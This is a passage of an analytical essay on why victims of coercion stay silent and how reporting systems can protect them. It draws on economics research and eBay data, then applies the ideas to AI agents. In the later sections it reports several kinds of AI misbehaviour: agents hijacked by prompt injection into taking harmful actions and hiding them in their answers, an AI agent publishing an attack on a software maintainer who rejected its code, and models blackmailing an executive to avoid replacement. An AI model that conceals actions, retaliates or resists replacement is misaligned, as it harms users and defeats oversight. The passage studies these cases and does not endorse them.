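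Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model this problem with an authority, a possible wrongdoer and a witness, who may also be the victim. The witness can complain to the authority. If the authority intervenes after every complaint and at no other time, any intervention proves that the witness complained, so the wrongdoer can threaten to punish the witness whenever the authority intervenes. If the threat works, the wrongdoer never has to carry it out, because the witness stays silent and no intervention follows. In their 2013 draft, Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the result "silent corruption".

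A low number of complaints can mean either that coercion is rare or that intimidation works. Suppose the police in two towns, each with 1,000 shops, receive 20 complaints of extortion. In one town, a gang extorts 20 shops and all of them complain. In the other, a gang extorts 400 shops and frightens 380 into silence.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose that the authority ignore some complaints and sometimes intervene without one, so that an intervention no longer proves that anyone complained. This makes intimidation more expensive, although it seems to waste information. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gang gains 10 by extorting a shop, loses 40 if the police inspect the shop, and spends 15 on punishing a shopkeeper. If the police inspect only after complaints, the threat of punishment keeps the shopkeeper quiet, so the gang keeps the 10 without spending the 15.

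If the police also inspect one in five silent shops at random, inspections cost the gang an average of 8 per shop, which still leaves it a profit of 2. But to keep its threat believable, the gang must punish the shopkeeper after every inspection, which costs another 3 on average and turns the profit into a loss of 1. It would also punish shopkeepers who had said nothing, which gives them less reason to stay silent. If the gang stops punishing shopkeepers, they can complain safely.

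In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, a 2014 version of the same work, Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that an authority should first get people to complain and only then increase enforcement, without making each intervention more revealing. The police might begin by inspecting 8% of shops that complain and 2% of those that don't, then raise these rates to 80% and 20% once complaints are coming in. A complaint makes an inspection four times as likely in both cases, so the gang learns no more from an inspection about whether a shop complained than it did before. The paper also shows that an authority can use complaints it cannot verify to calculate limits on how common wrongdoing could be, even if some witnesses have reasons to lie.

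### Mixing real complaints with random ones

A complaints register can use randomness in a similar way. Suppose coercers have threatened 100 of 1,000 firms, and all 100 report it. The system also files complaints in the names of 180 (20%) of the other 900 firms, chosen at random. The register then shows 280 complaints, of which 100 (36%) are real. Someone who sees a firm's name on the register can't tell whether the firm reported anything.

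Whoever runs the register can still estimate how many firms reported. If a share *r* of firms report, the share with a complaint is *r* + 0.2(1 − *r*). Setting this equal to 28% gives *r* = 10%, the true figure. The number of random complaints varies by chance, but with 1,000 firms the estimate would typically be off by only about 1.5 percentage points.

This calculation gives the number of firms that reported, which may be lower than the number coerced. If only half of the 100 victims reported, the register would show complaints for 24% of firms, and the calculation would give 5%.

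The random complaints protect a victim better from customers, competitors and other coercers than from its own coercer, which knows whom it threatened. If all the coercer's victims report, as in the example, every complaint in a victim's name is real. If half of them report, the register lists 50 real complaints and 10 random ones in the names of the 100 victims, so each is still 83% likely to be real. Issuing random complaints for 80% of the firms that don't report would lower this to 56%, but the estimate for all 1,000 firms would then typically be off by about 6 percentage points. A register is safer if it names only the coercer, provided the coercer has threatened enough firms that it can't tell which one complained.

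### Complaints that wait for a second victim

Victims may also hesitate because they don't want to be the first to accuse a powerful person or company. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) propose that victims deposit their complaints with a trusted intermediary, which passes them on only under conditions set in advance. For example, a victim of sexual harassment could ask the intermediary to send a complaint to the authorities only if at least one other person accuses the same harasser. They also discuss using such escrows for corporate whistleblowing.

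How much an escrow helps depends on how many victims the coercer has. The table assumes that each victim has a 10% chance of complaining openly but a 40% chance of using an escrow that requires two complaints, and that victims decide independently.

| Number of victims | Chance that at least one complains openly | Chance that the escrow releases complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% |
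| 3 | 27% | 35% |
| 5 | 41% | 66% |
| 20 | 88% | Over 99% |

With these figures, a coercer with only one or two victims is safer with the escrow than without it, even though victims are four times as willing to use it. The escrow works much better against a company that bullies dozens of suppliers. A victim could also complain openly, but would then lose the escrow's protection.

In 2015, Callisto, an American non-profit, began offering a matching service of this kind to university students who had been sexually assaulted. The number of matches alone does not measure how well such a service works. It could be low because few offenders have several victims or because few victims use the service.

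Requiring several accusations can also change how offenders behave. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) studies cases where the punishment is large compared with the offender's gain. An offender who has abused one person then has more reason to leave others alone, because a second accuser would make conviction more likely. A real victim therefore has less reason to expect anyone else to come forward. Potential accusers also want to report when they think others will, so their reports depend less on what happened. In the model, reports can become almost worthless as evidence and crime becomes common. Making the punishment milder is one remedy.

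*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) reaches a similar result when witnesses risk retaliation and a court combines several accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence. An escrow may avoid part of this problem if the authorities judge each complaint separately once they receive it.

### How eBay's sellers silenced buyers

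The online marketplace eBay has unusually good data on retaliation, although the stakes are much lower than in extortion. After each sale, the buyer and the seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. A buyer who complained about a seller risked a negative rating in return. That rating mattered because about 65% of users had both bought and sold, and eBay combined each user's ratings from both roles into one public score.

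*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions in seven countries from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left a bad rating, the seller's came second more than 85% of the time. Half of the sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own did so in less than a day.

Open retaliation was rare, affecting less than 1.2% of the transactions in which both sides left a rating. But buyers avoided it by saying nothing or by waiting for the seller to rate them first. In samples from the United States and Germany, fewer than 2% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn. Yet Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions. The number of retaliatory ratings is therefore a poor measure of how many complaints the threat of retaliation prevented.

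In 2007 eBay began letting buyers leave extra one-to-five-star ratings for things such as delivery speed and the accuracy of the description. It published only the averages, and only once a seller had at least ten ratings, so sellers could not identify who had rated them badly. About 15% of buyers who gave the lowest anonymous rating still gave a positive public one. Sellers gave these buyers a negative rating in return 0.4% of the time, compared with 46.8% for buyers whose public rating was also negative.

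Bolton and colleagues also tested different rating systems in a laboratory market with 192 participants. In each round, a seller auctioned an item to three bidders and then chose what quality to deliver. With open two-way ratings, traders achieved only 47% of the possible gains from trade. Adding an anonymous rating by buyers raised those gains by 27%. Keeping both sides' ratings hidden until both had decided raised them by 16%, but this could easily be due to chance. It also reduced the share of buyers leaving a rating from about 80% to 68%.

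RentACoder, a website for hiring programmers, switched to hidden ratings in 2005. The average rating hardly changed, but the correlation between the two sides' ratings dropped from 0.62 to 0.21, which suggests that they had been rewarding or punishing each other.

In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving neutral or negative ratings for buyers. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, measured the effect using the anonymous ratings, which eBay had left unchanged. They followed about 15,000 users, of whom 5,224 had enough anonymous ratings for the main analysis. The average rose from 4.706 to 4.764 stars, enough to move a seller from about the 40th to the 60th percentile. Sellers with below-average ratings improved almost three times as much as the others. The new rule probably caused the rise, because ratings had barely changed in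 the months before it, but eBay applied it to everyone at once, which left no comparison group.

Two studies found that the quality of trade on eBay improved once buyers could complain without fear of a bad rating, but they disagree about why. Klein and colleagues found no increase in the number of sellers leaving, and concluded that existing sellers had started to behave better. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, attributed 49% to 77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or losing market share. This disagreement matters for predicting the effects of safer reporting on coercers, since those that can't easily reform might move elsewhere.

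Letting people withdraw complaints can reintroduce the problem. eBay used to let a buyer and seller withdraw negative ratings if both agreed, which gave a seller with a bad rating a reason to leave one in return and then offer to cancel both. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) found that such an option distorted ratings and reduced trust in laboratory markets. Similarly, a coercer could demand that the victim withdraw a report as well as pay.

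### When the report is the threat

Neither the eBay rule nor the laboratory test shows what to do about dishonest complaints. In the laboratory, buyers paid automatically and could not cheat, so every bad rating from a seller was retaliation or a mistake. In a real market, a buyer can demand an undeserved refund by threatening a bad review. Etsy, a marketplace for craft goods, forbids this.

*The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) describes a network of Airbnb hosts who changed guests' accommodation at the last minute and wrote scathing reviews of those who complained. A bad review would make it harder for a guest to rent from anyone else, so by threatening one, the hosts could keep guests' money without providing what they had promised.

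In Barron and Guo's model, a firm deals with a long series of workers, one at a time. Each worker decides how hard to work, and the firm then decides how much to pay. The worker sends a message to all later workers, who never see the work or the payment themselves. If workers report honestly, these messages can sustain cooperation. The firm pays a diligent worker because a bad report would make later workers stop making an effort.

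Suppose a firm pays a worker 60 for hard work that costs the worker 40 and is worth 100 to the firm. A diligent worker ends up 20 ahead. But a bad report would cost the firm 80 in future profits, and a worker who does nothing can threaten to send one unless the firm pays 79. The firm loses less by paying, so the idle worker ends up 79 ahead.

Because every worker has the same temptation, nobody works. The firm then has no future profits to lose from bad reports, so it stops paying. Barron and Guo prove that once workers can make such threats, effort and pay are zero in every equilibrium of the basic model.

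The result assumes that workers carry out their threats. Barron and Guo show that similar problems arise if workers bargain with the firm over what to report or care about keeping their word, but not if they strictly prefer to tell the truth. They don't expect every worker to make threats. If only some do, some cooperation survives, but honest workers suffer too. The best response is usually to punish the firm less after a bad report, which makes extortion less profitable but also means the firm will pay less for honest work.

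False accusations complicate the argument that a bad name can deter coercion. If counterparts would believe them too, anyone could extort an innocent firm by threatening to accuse it. In the earlier example of 50 counterparts who would each withdraw business worth 1, a false accuser could demand almost 50. If the firm paid and kept quiet, a system meant to expose extortion would have created another hidden case of it.

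Averaging many ratings reduces the power to threaten a seller with a bad one. If a seller has 100 ratings with an average of 4.80 stars, a single one-star rating lowers the average only to 4.76. A seller with the same average from ten ratings would fall to 4.45, so small sellers remain easier to threaten. Averaging also makes an honest complaint against a large seller count for less.

### Which investigations help

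Barron and Guo use "leverage" for the harshest punishment a worker can trigger with a report. Cooperation collapses in their model because idle workers have as much leverage as diligent ones. An investigation helps if it gives diligent workers more leverage than idle ones.

Investigating how hard the worker worked can give workers a reason to work. Suppose an inspector approves 90% of diligent workers and, by mistake, 20% of idle ones, and later workers ignore complaints from anyone the inspector did not approve. If an accepted complaint costs the firm 80, the firm expects to lose 72 by refusing to pay a diligent worker but only 16 by refusing an idle one. After subtracting the 40 that effort costs, a diligent worker can gain up to 32, while an idle one can gain only up to 16, so the worker can gain more by working.

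The inspector's mistakes still cost the firm money. Working pays better than idling only if an accepted complaint costs the firm at least 57. At 57, the firm pays a diligent worker about 51, which is 11 more than the effort costs. A more accurate inspector would reduce this extra payment.

Investigating the firm's payments usually doesn't help, even though the firm is the one accused of cheating. An audit may show that the firm did not pay, but not whether the worker deserved payment. A firm that cheats a diligent worker leaves the same record as one that refuses to give in to an idle worker. Barron and Guo find exceptions only under strict conditions on how payments affect the audit's results, and even then the firm is sometimes punished when everyone has behaved as the arrangement requires.

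A lasting relationship can also discourage false reports. If the firm and the worker expect to work together again, the firm can lose the worker's goodwill by refusing to pay for good work or by giving in to a threat from a worker who did none. Suppose continued goodwill is worth 20 to each side, and a bad public report costs the firm another 20. Refusing to pay a diligent worker then costs the firm 40. Refusing to pay an idle one costs it nothing overall, because the goodwill it keeps is worth as much as the report costs. The idle worker also loses 20 by damaging the relationship. The difference between working and idling is therefore 60, so the arrangement can sustain work that costs the worker up to 60, provided the firm cares enough about the future.

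Weak relationships give less protection. Barron and Guo cite a General Motors car plant in Fremont, California, where workers in the 1980s got away with absenteeism and drug use on the job by threatening to file formal grievances. Productivity was low, and the plant eventually closed.

### What a reporting system has to verify

The same distinction applies to reports of extortion. A bank record can prove that a company paid someone, and a contract can prove that a supplier cut its prices, but neither proves that a threat was the reason. An investigator also needs evidence of the threat and of what would have happened without it, for instance whether the buyer really had another supplier ready. The supplier's own conduct matters too, because a supplier that had repeatedly delivered late might complain of bullying to escape a penalty.

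False accusations are a smaller problem with ransomware, because damaged systems and copied files can show that an attack took place. False accusations matter much more for ordinary companies, because they can lose customers over them.

Verifying a victim's report can expose the victim. A threatening message may prove the case but also identify the only person who received it. An authority can reduce this risk by using complaints to decide where to inspect, adding some random inspections, and punishing a company only for what the inspectors find. The inspectors can then seek evidence from several of the people or firms the company deals with, so that the public case doesn't rest on one person's complaint. False accusers would also have less power, because a complaint alone would lead to an inspection rather than an immediate loss of business.

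Inspectors must also be able to tell when the accused has faked evidence. Barron and Guo warn that a guest accused by an Airbnb host would have reason to fabricate proof of the host's bad behavior, so that others would ignore the host's review. A company accused of coercion could likewise invent a cheaper offer from another supplier to make its threat look like ordinary bargaining. Inspectors would therefore need to confirm the offer with that supplier without revealing who had complained.

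## Would AI agents or the people they act for reveal a forced concession?

When a gang extorts a company, somebody who works there knows about it. That may change if an AI agent does the company's purchasing or negotiates with its suppliers. A coercer can then threaten the agent, and the agent can give in before anyone at the company hears of the threat. Others who deal with the company will learn of the concession from the victim's side only if the agent tells them, or tells someone at the company who then tells them.

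Suppose an agent reports 90% of forced concessions to its principal, and the principal makes 10% of those public, roughly the rate at which ransomware victims that pay disclose it. Counterparts would then learn of 9% of concessions. That share would rise only to 10% if the agent reported every concession, and would fall to 5% if it reported half. An honest agent can't make up for a secretive principal unless it is free to warn others itself.

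### What an agent leaves out of its answer

An agent can leave its principal uninformed without intending to deceive. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) point out that an agent works with a limited amount of text at once, and that whatever it reads there stays private unless the agent passes it on. The principal seldom sees the reasoning behind a decision, and the agent may write its explanation afterwards. The principal could check every step, but doing so takes a lot of work.

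Economists often recommend paying for results when effort is hard to see. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, the owner of a gold mine can't tell whether a worker is trying. Offering a bonus for a good find raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. This works because the owner can see the gold. But if Bob's agent abandons a local market, Bob sees the loss but not whether a threat caused it.

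Scoring an agent on results could even teach it to hide threats. Suppose an agent loses 2 points for a concession it reports and 10 for one its principal finds in the logs, and the principal reads one log in twenty. An agent that hides a concession then loses half a point on average, so training would favour hiding it. To reverse this, the principal would have to read more than one log in five or stop deducting points for reported concessions.

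*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents would do something harmful and give no sign of it in their answers. The data come from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and government institutes. Participants tried to hijack agents by planting instructions in something the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

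The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer concealed this. Seven scenarios required only the harmful action, so the user might have noticed some of those attacks. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, but success rates differed widely between models.

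| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Harmful actions that the final answer also concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 24% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate of the 13 models and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest. Opus seldom took the harmful action, and when it did, its answer failed the concealment test about three times in four, despite the attacker's efforts to prevent that. The shares in the last column may be too high, because participants saw each answer before deciding whether to submit it for judging and had little reason to submit one that exposed the attack. A user could also discover the harmful action in the log of the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

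The competition is only indirect evidence about extortion, because the participants hijacked the agents rather than threatening them. A hijacked agent may not recognise that anything is wrong, whereas an agent that gives in to a threat must have understood it and so has something to report. The attackers also tried to conceal their attacks, saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one attempt.

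If a coercer cares whether the principal finds out, it can also demand silence, and the competition shows that outsiders can sometimes get an agent to keep things from its user. Newer models may resist better. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

### How agents respond to threats

Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models with actual threats, though for a different purpose. They wanted to give agents a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the principal values. For example, Bob's agent might care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead and is just as likely to get what she wants, but Bob isn't harmed if his agent refuses.

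The test used 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in a business directory. The agent could give in or ignore the threat, but it could not tell the police or anyone else. Oesterheld and colleagues mention messaging the police only as an example of a response that would complicate their method. In one of the threats they wrote, a crime syndicate says it will force a woman out of her home unless she stops helping the police, so giving in would mean keeping quiet.

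In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, but even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on pineapple pizzas, as readily as to serious ones. The researchers therefore told the models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to silly ones. The concessions reflect those instructions, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent would concede without being told when to. The models are also old, as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024 or earlier.

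Two methods made agents respond to both kinds of threat in nearly the same way. One retrained the model, and the other had it translate each threat to burn money into the corresponding ordinary threat before responding. Such a surrogate goal protects Bob when his agent refuses, but it doesn't make concessions rarer or more likely to become public. It might make concessions harder to expose, since a complaint that Alice had threatened to burn her own money would puzzle most people.

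In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) had four agents share a resource, such as a fishery, and discuss in each round how much to take. In the version with threats, they instructed one agent to take 25 units every month and to warn the others that it would take everything if they objected. With agents built on GPT-4.1-mini, a combined score for the group's stability, income and fairness fell from 100 to 20 in the fishery, and by about 85% in two similar settings.

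The score does not show whether the other three agents gave in. The resource could run out whether they made room for the threatening agent or defied it by taking their usual share. The study describes no authority or outsider they could report the threats to. They also had little to reveal to one another, because the agent made its threats in the group's own discussions, where all the victims learned of them. The group still did badly. The victims' opinion of the agent could hardly restrain it, because its instructions ruled out negotiation.

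Some of the six models in this study are also weak or old. Groups of agents built on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, exhausted the resource after about one round even when every agent had instructions to cooperate.

### Experiments with gossip

The closest experiments on the second step, telling other counterparts, concern gossip. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents built on language models play a donation game. In each round, a donor decides whether to give up a benefit so that a recipient gets a larger one. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never return the favour, and a self-interested donor has reason to give only if future partners will hear about it. In one version, only the donor and the recipient know what the donor did. In the other, the recipient sends everyone a message about it in one of five tones, from praise to criticism.

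In theory, gossip can sustain giving if the game has no known end and the agents care enough about the future. If a gift costs the donor 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, agents must value the next round's income at least a third as much as this round's. But a population in which nobody ever gives is also stable, for instance if recipients' messages are untruthful.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs for each version of the game.

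| Model | Donors who gave, without gossip | Donors who gave, with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Gossip increased giving for every model, although the three lowest figures in the last column varied a lot between runs. It also raised returns in an investment game and a simulated online market. When a donor refused to give, the last four models in the table, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, mostly criticised the donor, while the first four mostly commented neutrally. Others can still learn what happened from a neutral comment, but such a comment can also be nearly as evasive as businesses' claims to clients that they were having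 "tech issues".

The agents also coped fairly well with bad actors. As they gained experience with an agent that never gave anything, they gave it less. When two agents conspired to praise each other and slander the rest, the honest agents still ended up better off than the conspirators with most models, because the agents compared what they heard with their own experience.

These agents, however, lost nothing by being honest, since Zhu and colleagues describe criticism as a punishment that takes nothing from the sender. Criticizing a donor also reveals no weakness, because a donor can withhold a gift from anyone, whereas an agent that admits to a concession shows others that threats work on it. The accused donor never meets its accuser again, so it can't retaliate as eBay's sellers did.

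A closer test would charge agents for each message and let later partners make threats, where the obvious targets would be agents that had admitted conceding. Speaking could then lose an agent more than it gained, and the reasoning models would probably gossip much less, because their giving followed their incentives closely. They gave when a good reputation was worth having, mostly stopped when the game had a known last round, even with gossip, and tended to give less when future income counted for less.

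Agents may also fail to learn that reports are useful. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, studied a similar game with agents that learn from rewards and do not use language models. Sending a message brings no direct reward, and any benefit comes later, through changes in how other agents treat one another and eventually the sender.

Four existing training methods failed to teach agents this. In every setting that required the agent to treat cases differently, they produced one that always gave the same output. A new method that calculates the indirect effects reached 99% of the return from full cooperation. An agent that sends the same message about everyone gives its listeners no information, so ordinary training could produce something like silence even in an agent with no reason to hide anything.

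In *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), agents can't choose whether to gossip, because each automatically averages its opinions of the others with those of every agent within a set distance. This distance affected how much the agents cooperated. In a game where agents harvest apples and can temporarily knock each other out of play, spreading opinions made them more peaceful and left more apples to regrow. This supports the idea that a bad reputation restrains aggression once others hear about it. But Wu and Silva also built each agent's reputation into its reward, so part of the restraint was by design.

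### Why agents might speak more freely than firms

An agent that receives a threat by message has a written record of it, which makes extortion easier to prove. An agent can also warn a thousand counterparts with little effort. But ransomware victims have kept quiet because they feared lawsuits, lost customers and further demands, and a company that uses an agent has the same fears. The company usually controls the agent's logs too, so it can decide who sees them, and outsiders may doubt a log that the company could have edited.

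Agents that refuse have a better reason to speak. A company that refuses a ransom must admit that intruders got into its systems, but an agent that refuses a threat made in a negotiation has no such failure to admit. An agent that refuses all threats on principle also benefits from being known for it, because coercers then have less reason to threaten it. It can publish every threat it receives along with its refusal, and each report damages the coercer's reputation for predation. Suppose a coercer threatens 20 agents, four refuse on principle, and each of the four independently has an even chance of saying so publicly. The chance that at least one exposes the coercer is 94%, even if the other 16 give in and say nothing.

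A coercer can avoid this by finding out which agents refuse. If agents are well known for refusing, the coercer will leave them alone and threaten only those that might give in. The agents most willing to report threats would then receive very few, and the victims would be the ones with something to hide. Agents that refuse are more useful as informants when coercers can't identify them in advance, but then they lose the protection of being known to refuse.

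In early 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog and drew a great deal of attention to it. He had made no concession that he might want to hide, and the attack was already online, so he had little to lose by answering. As with Norsk Hydro and Coinbase, his public refusal shows little about what people do when they give in. The agent also made no demand backed by a threat before the attack, so this was retaliation rather than extortion.

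Agents have gone further in simulations. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models that learned they were about to be replaced acted against the people they worked for. In the best known experiment, some models tried to blackmail the executive responsible. The executive was fictional, so the experiment could not show whether a real executive would have told anyone about the threat.

### Copies that share a weakness

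A company that admits to paying a ransom mainly exposes itself to further demands. An AI agent that admits to giving in may expose many other companies too, because thousands of them can use copies of the same model. If a coercer learns that one copy gave in to a threat, it has reason to try the same threat on the others. This is an inference, not an experimental finding, but a simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be.

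Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a model is soft, meaning it gives in to half of all threats, and a 90% chance that it is firm, meaning it gives in to only one in twenty. They expect it to give in 9.5% of the time. If they learn that one copy gave in, the chance that the model is soft rises to 53%, and they now expect every copy to give in 29% of the time. For the coercer in the earlier example, who gains 10 from a concession and loses 2 by carrying out a threat, threats are worthwhile if the victim concedes more than about 17% of the time. One known concession would therefore make every copy worth threatening. The same admission by a human company, which has no copies, would mainly change expectations about that company.

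A public refusal by one copy also changes what coercers expect from every other copy. In this example, if any two copies then publicly refused similar threats, the expected rate of concession would fall to about 16%, just low enough to make threats unprofitable again. A developer whose model usually refuses might therefore do better to publish all its copies' responses, including the occasional concession, while one whose model often gives in would do better to publish nothing.

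The hijacking competition offers some evidence that copies of a model share weaknesses. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the model each had originally fooled, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models in the competition, including other companies' models. But none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

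CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a US government account of the competition, suggests that attacks which work across models may exploit weaknesses the models share. If the same holds for threats, a concession by a model known to be hard to fool would suggest that the same threat could work on many other models and harm their users.

A coercer might learn less from the first concession than the calculation assumes, because two companies that give the same model different instructions might get quite different responses to the same threat. In Oesterheld and colleagues' tests, models that apparently never gave in started giving in sometimes because the researchers changed the models' instructions. A developer can also retrain a model or change its instructions after a concession, which would fix every copy at once. Users therefore have a strong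 reason to tell the developer, but they can do so in confidence, and the developer has good reason to keep the matter quiet at least until the fix is ready.

Running many copies of an agent also changes who benefits from a warning. In the earlier example of a firm whose account of an attack would save 1,000 similar firms £200 each, the victim kept quiet because the others would get nearly all the benefit. If the 1,000 potential victims were instead copies of one agent run by a single company, that company would save the whole £200,000, so it would make sure its agents reported threats internally. But it would only need to warn its own agents, so the coercer's other counterparts would still hear nothing.

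Users and the developer may disagree about whether to make a concession public. A user whose agent gave in might want to warn others or demand compensation. If coercers then tried the same threat on other copies of the agent, that user would bear only a small part of the harm, while the developer would bear more of it through lost customers. The developer could offer users money or better terms in return for confidentiality, as companies do when they settle lawsuits.

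### Telling only those who commit themselves

A victim would have less to fear if it could share its account only with counterparts that had committed not to exploit it. People usually can't make such commitments verifiable, but computer programs might be able to. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyses what agents could achieve if each could reveal private information on condition that the others had made suitable commitments.

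Their main example concerns two countries that dispute a territory. The first offers a split, and the second accepts it or goes to war. Suppose, with invented figures, that the territory is worth 1 and that war does each side 0.1 worth of damage. The second country would win 80% of the time if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, so war is worth 0.7 to a strong country and 0.2 to a weak one. The first country thinks there is a 10% chance that the army is strong. Its best offer is 0.2, which a weak country accepts and a strong one rejects. If the army is in fact strong, the countries fight, and the first ends up with 0.1 on average and the second with 0.7. Both would have been better off if the first had kept 0.2 of the territory and the second had taken 0.8.

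The second country could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover which of two places it defends badly. That knowledge would make a surprise attack worthwhile for the first country. Without it, the first country would not risk an attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. If the second country would lose 0.15 from the attack, more than the 0.1 it would gain from the better split, it keeps the inspectors out and the countries go to war.

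Unravelling fails here because the second country can't reveal the good news about its army without revealing its weak point too. A company that has given in to a coercer faces a similar difficulty. Disclosing what happened would help others deal with the coercer, but would also show that the company gives in to threats.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side hands its decisions to a program that can respond to the other side's program. The second country's program admits the inspectors only if the first country's program will offer the 0.2 to 0.8 split and leave the weak point alone. If the first country submits any other program, the second reveals nothing and fights. Neither side then gains by changing its program.

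They prove a result of this kind for any number of players. Any outcome the players could bring about together can be stable, provided each player expects to do at least as well as it could if the others joined forces to punish it. This includes outcomes that waste nothing, such as a peaceful split. If a player departs from the agreement, it learns none of the others' secrets, but the others still share information among themselves to punish it.

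Agents could in principle use such programs to warn each other about a coercer. A victim's program might reveal the concession only to agents whose programs would stop dealing with the coercer and would not themselves threaten the victim. The complaint escrows described earlier do something similar but need a trusted intermediary, which DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs do not. Applying their result to past concessions would extend it, however, because the private information in their model is something each player knows at the start, such as the strength of its army.

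The result also rests on strong assumptions. Players can withhold information but cannot lie about it, their programs bind them completely, and each program can respond to all the others. Players also share a trustworthy source of randomness, in case the agreement requires one. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current systems lack such abilities and present the result as an ideal to work towards. In the simplest version, each program cooperates only if the others exactly match the expected programs, so a harmless difference between two companies' software would trigger the punishment. To avoid this, they also describe programs that respond to how the others behave rather than to their exact code, although the resulting agreements are only approximately stable.

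Even with these abilities, agents might not warn each other. As with the folk theorem for repeated games, the stable outcomes include bad ones, in which a coercer takes nearly everything the others could not protect by themselves. The coercer's own program might also punish any agent whose program passes on warnings. In the model, everyone submits a program at the same time, but in a commitment race the coercer tries to bind itself before the others have chosen their programs.
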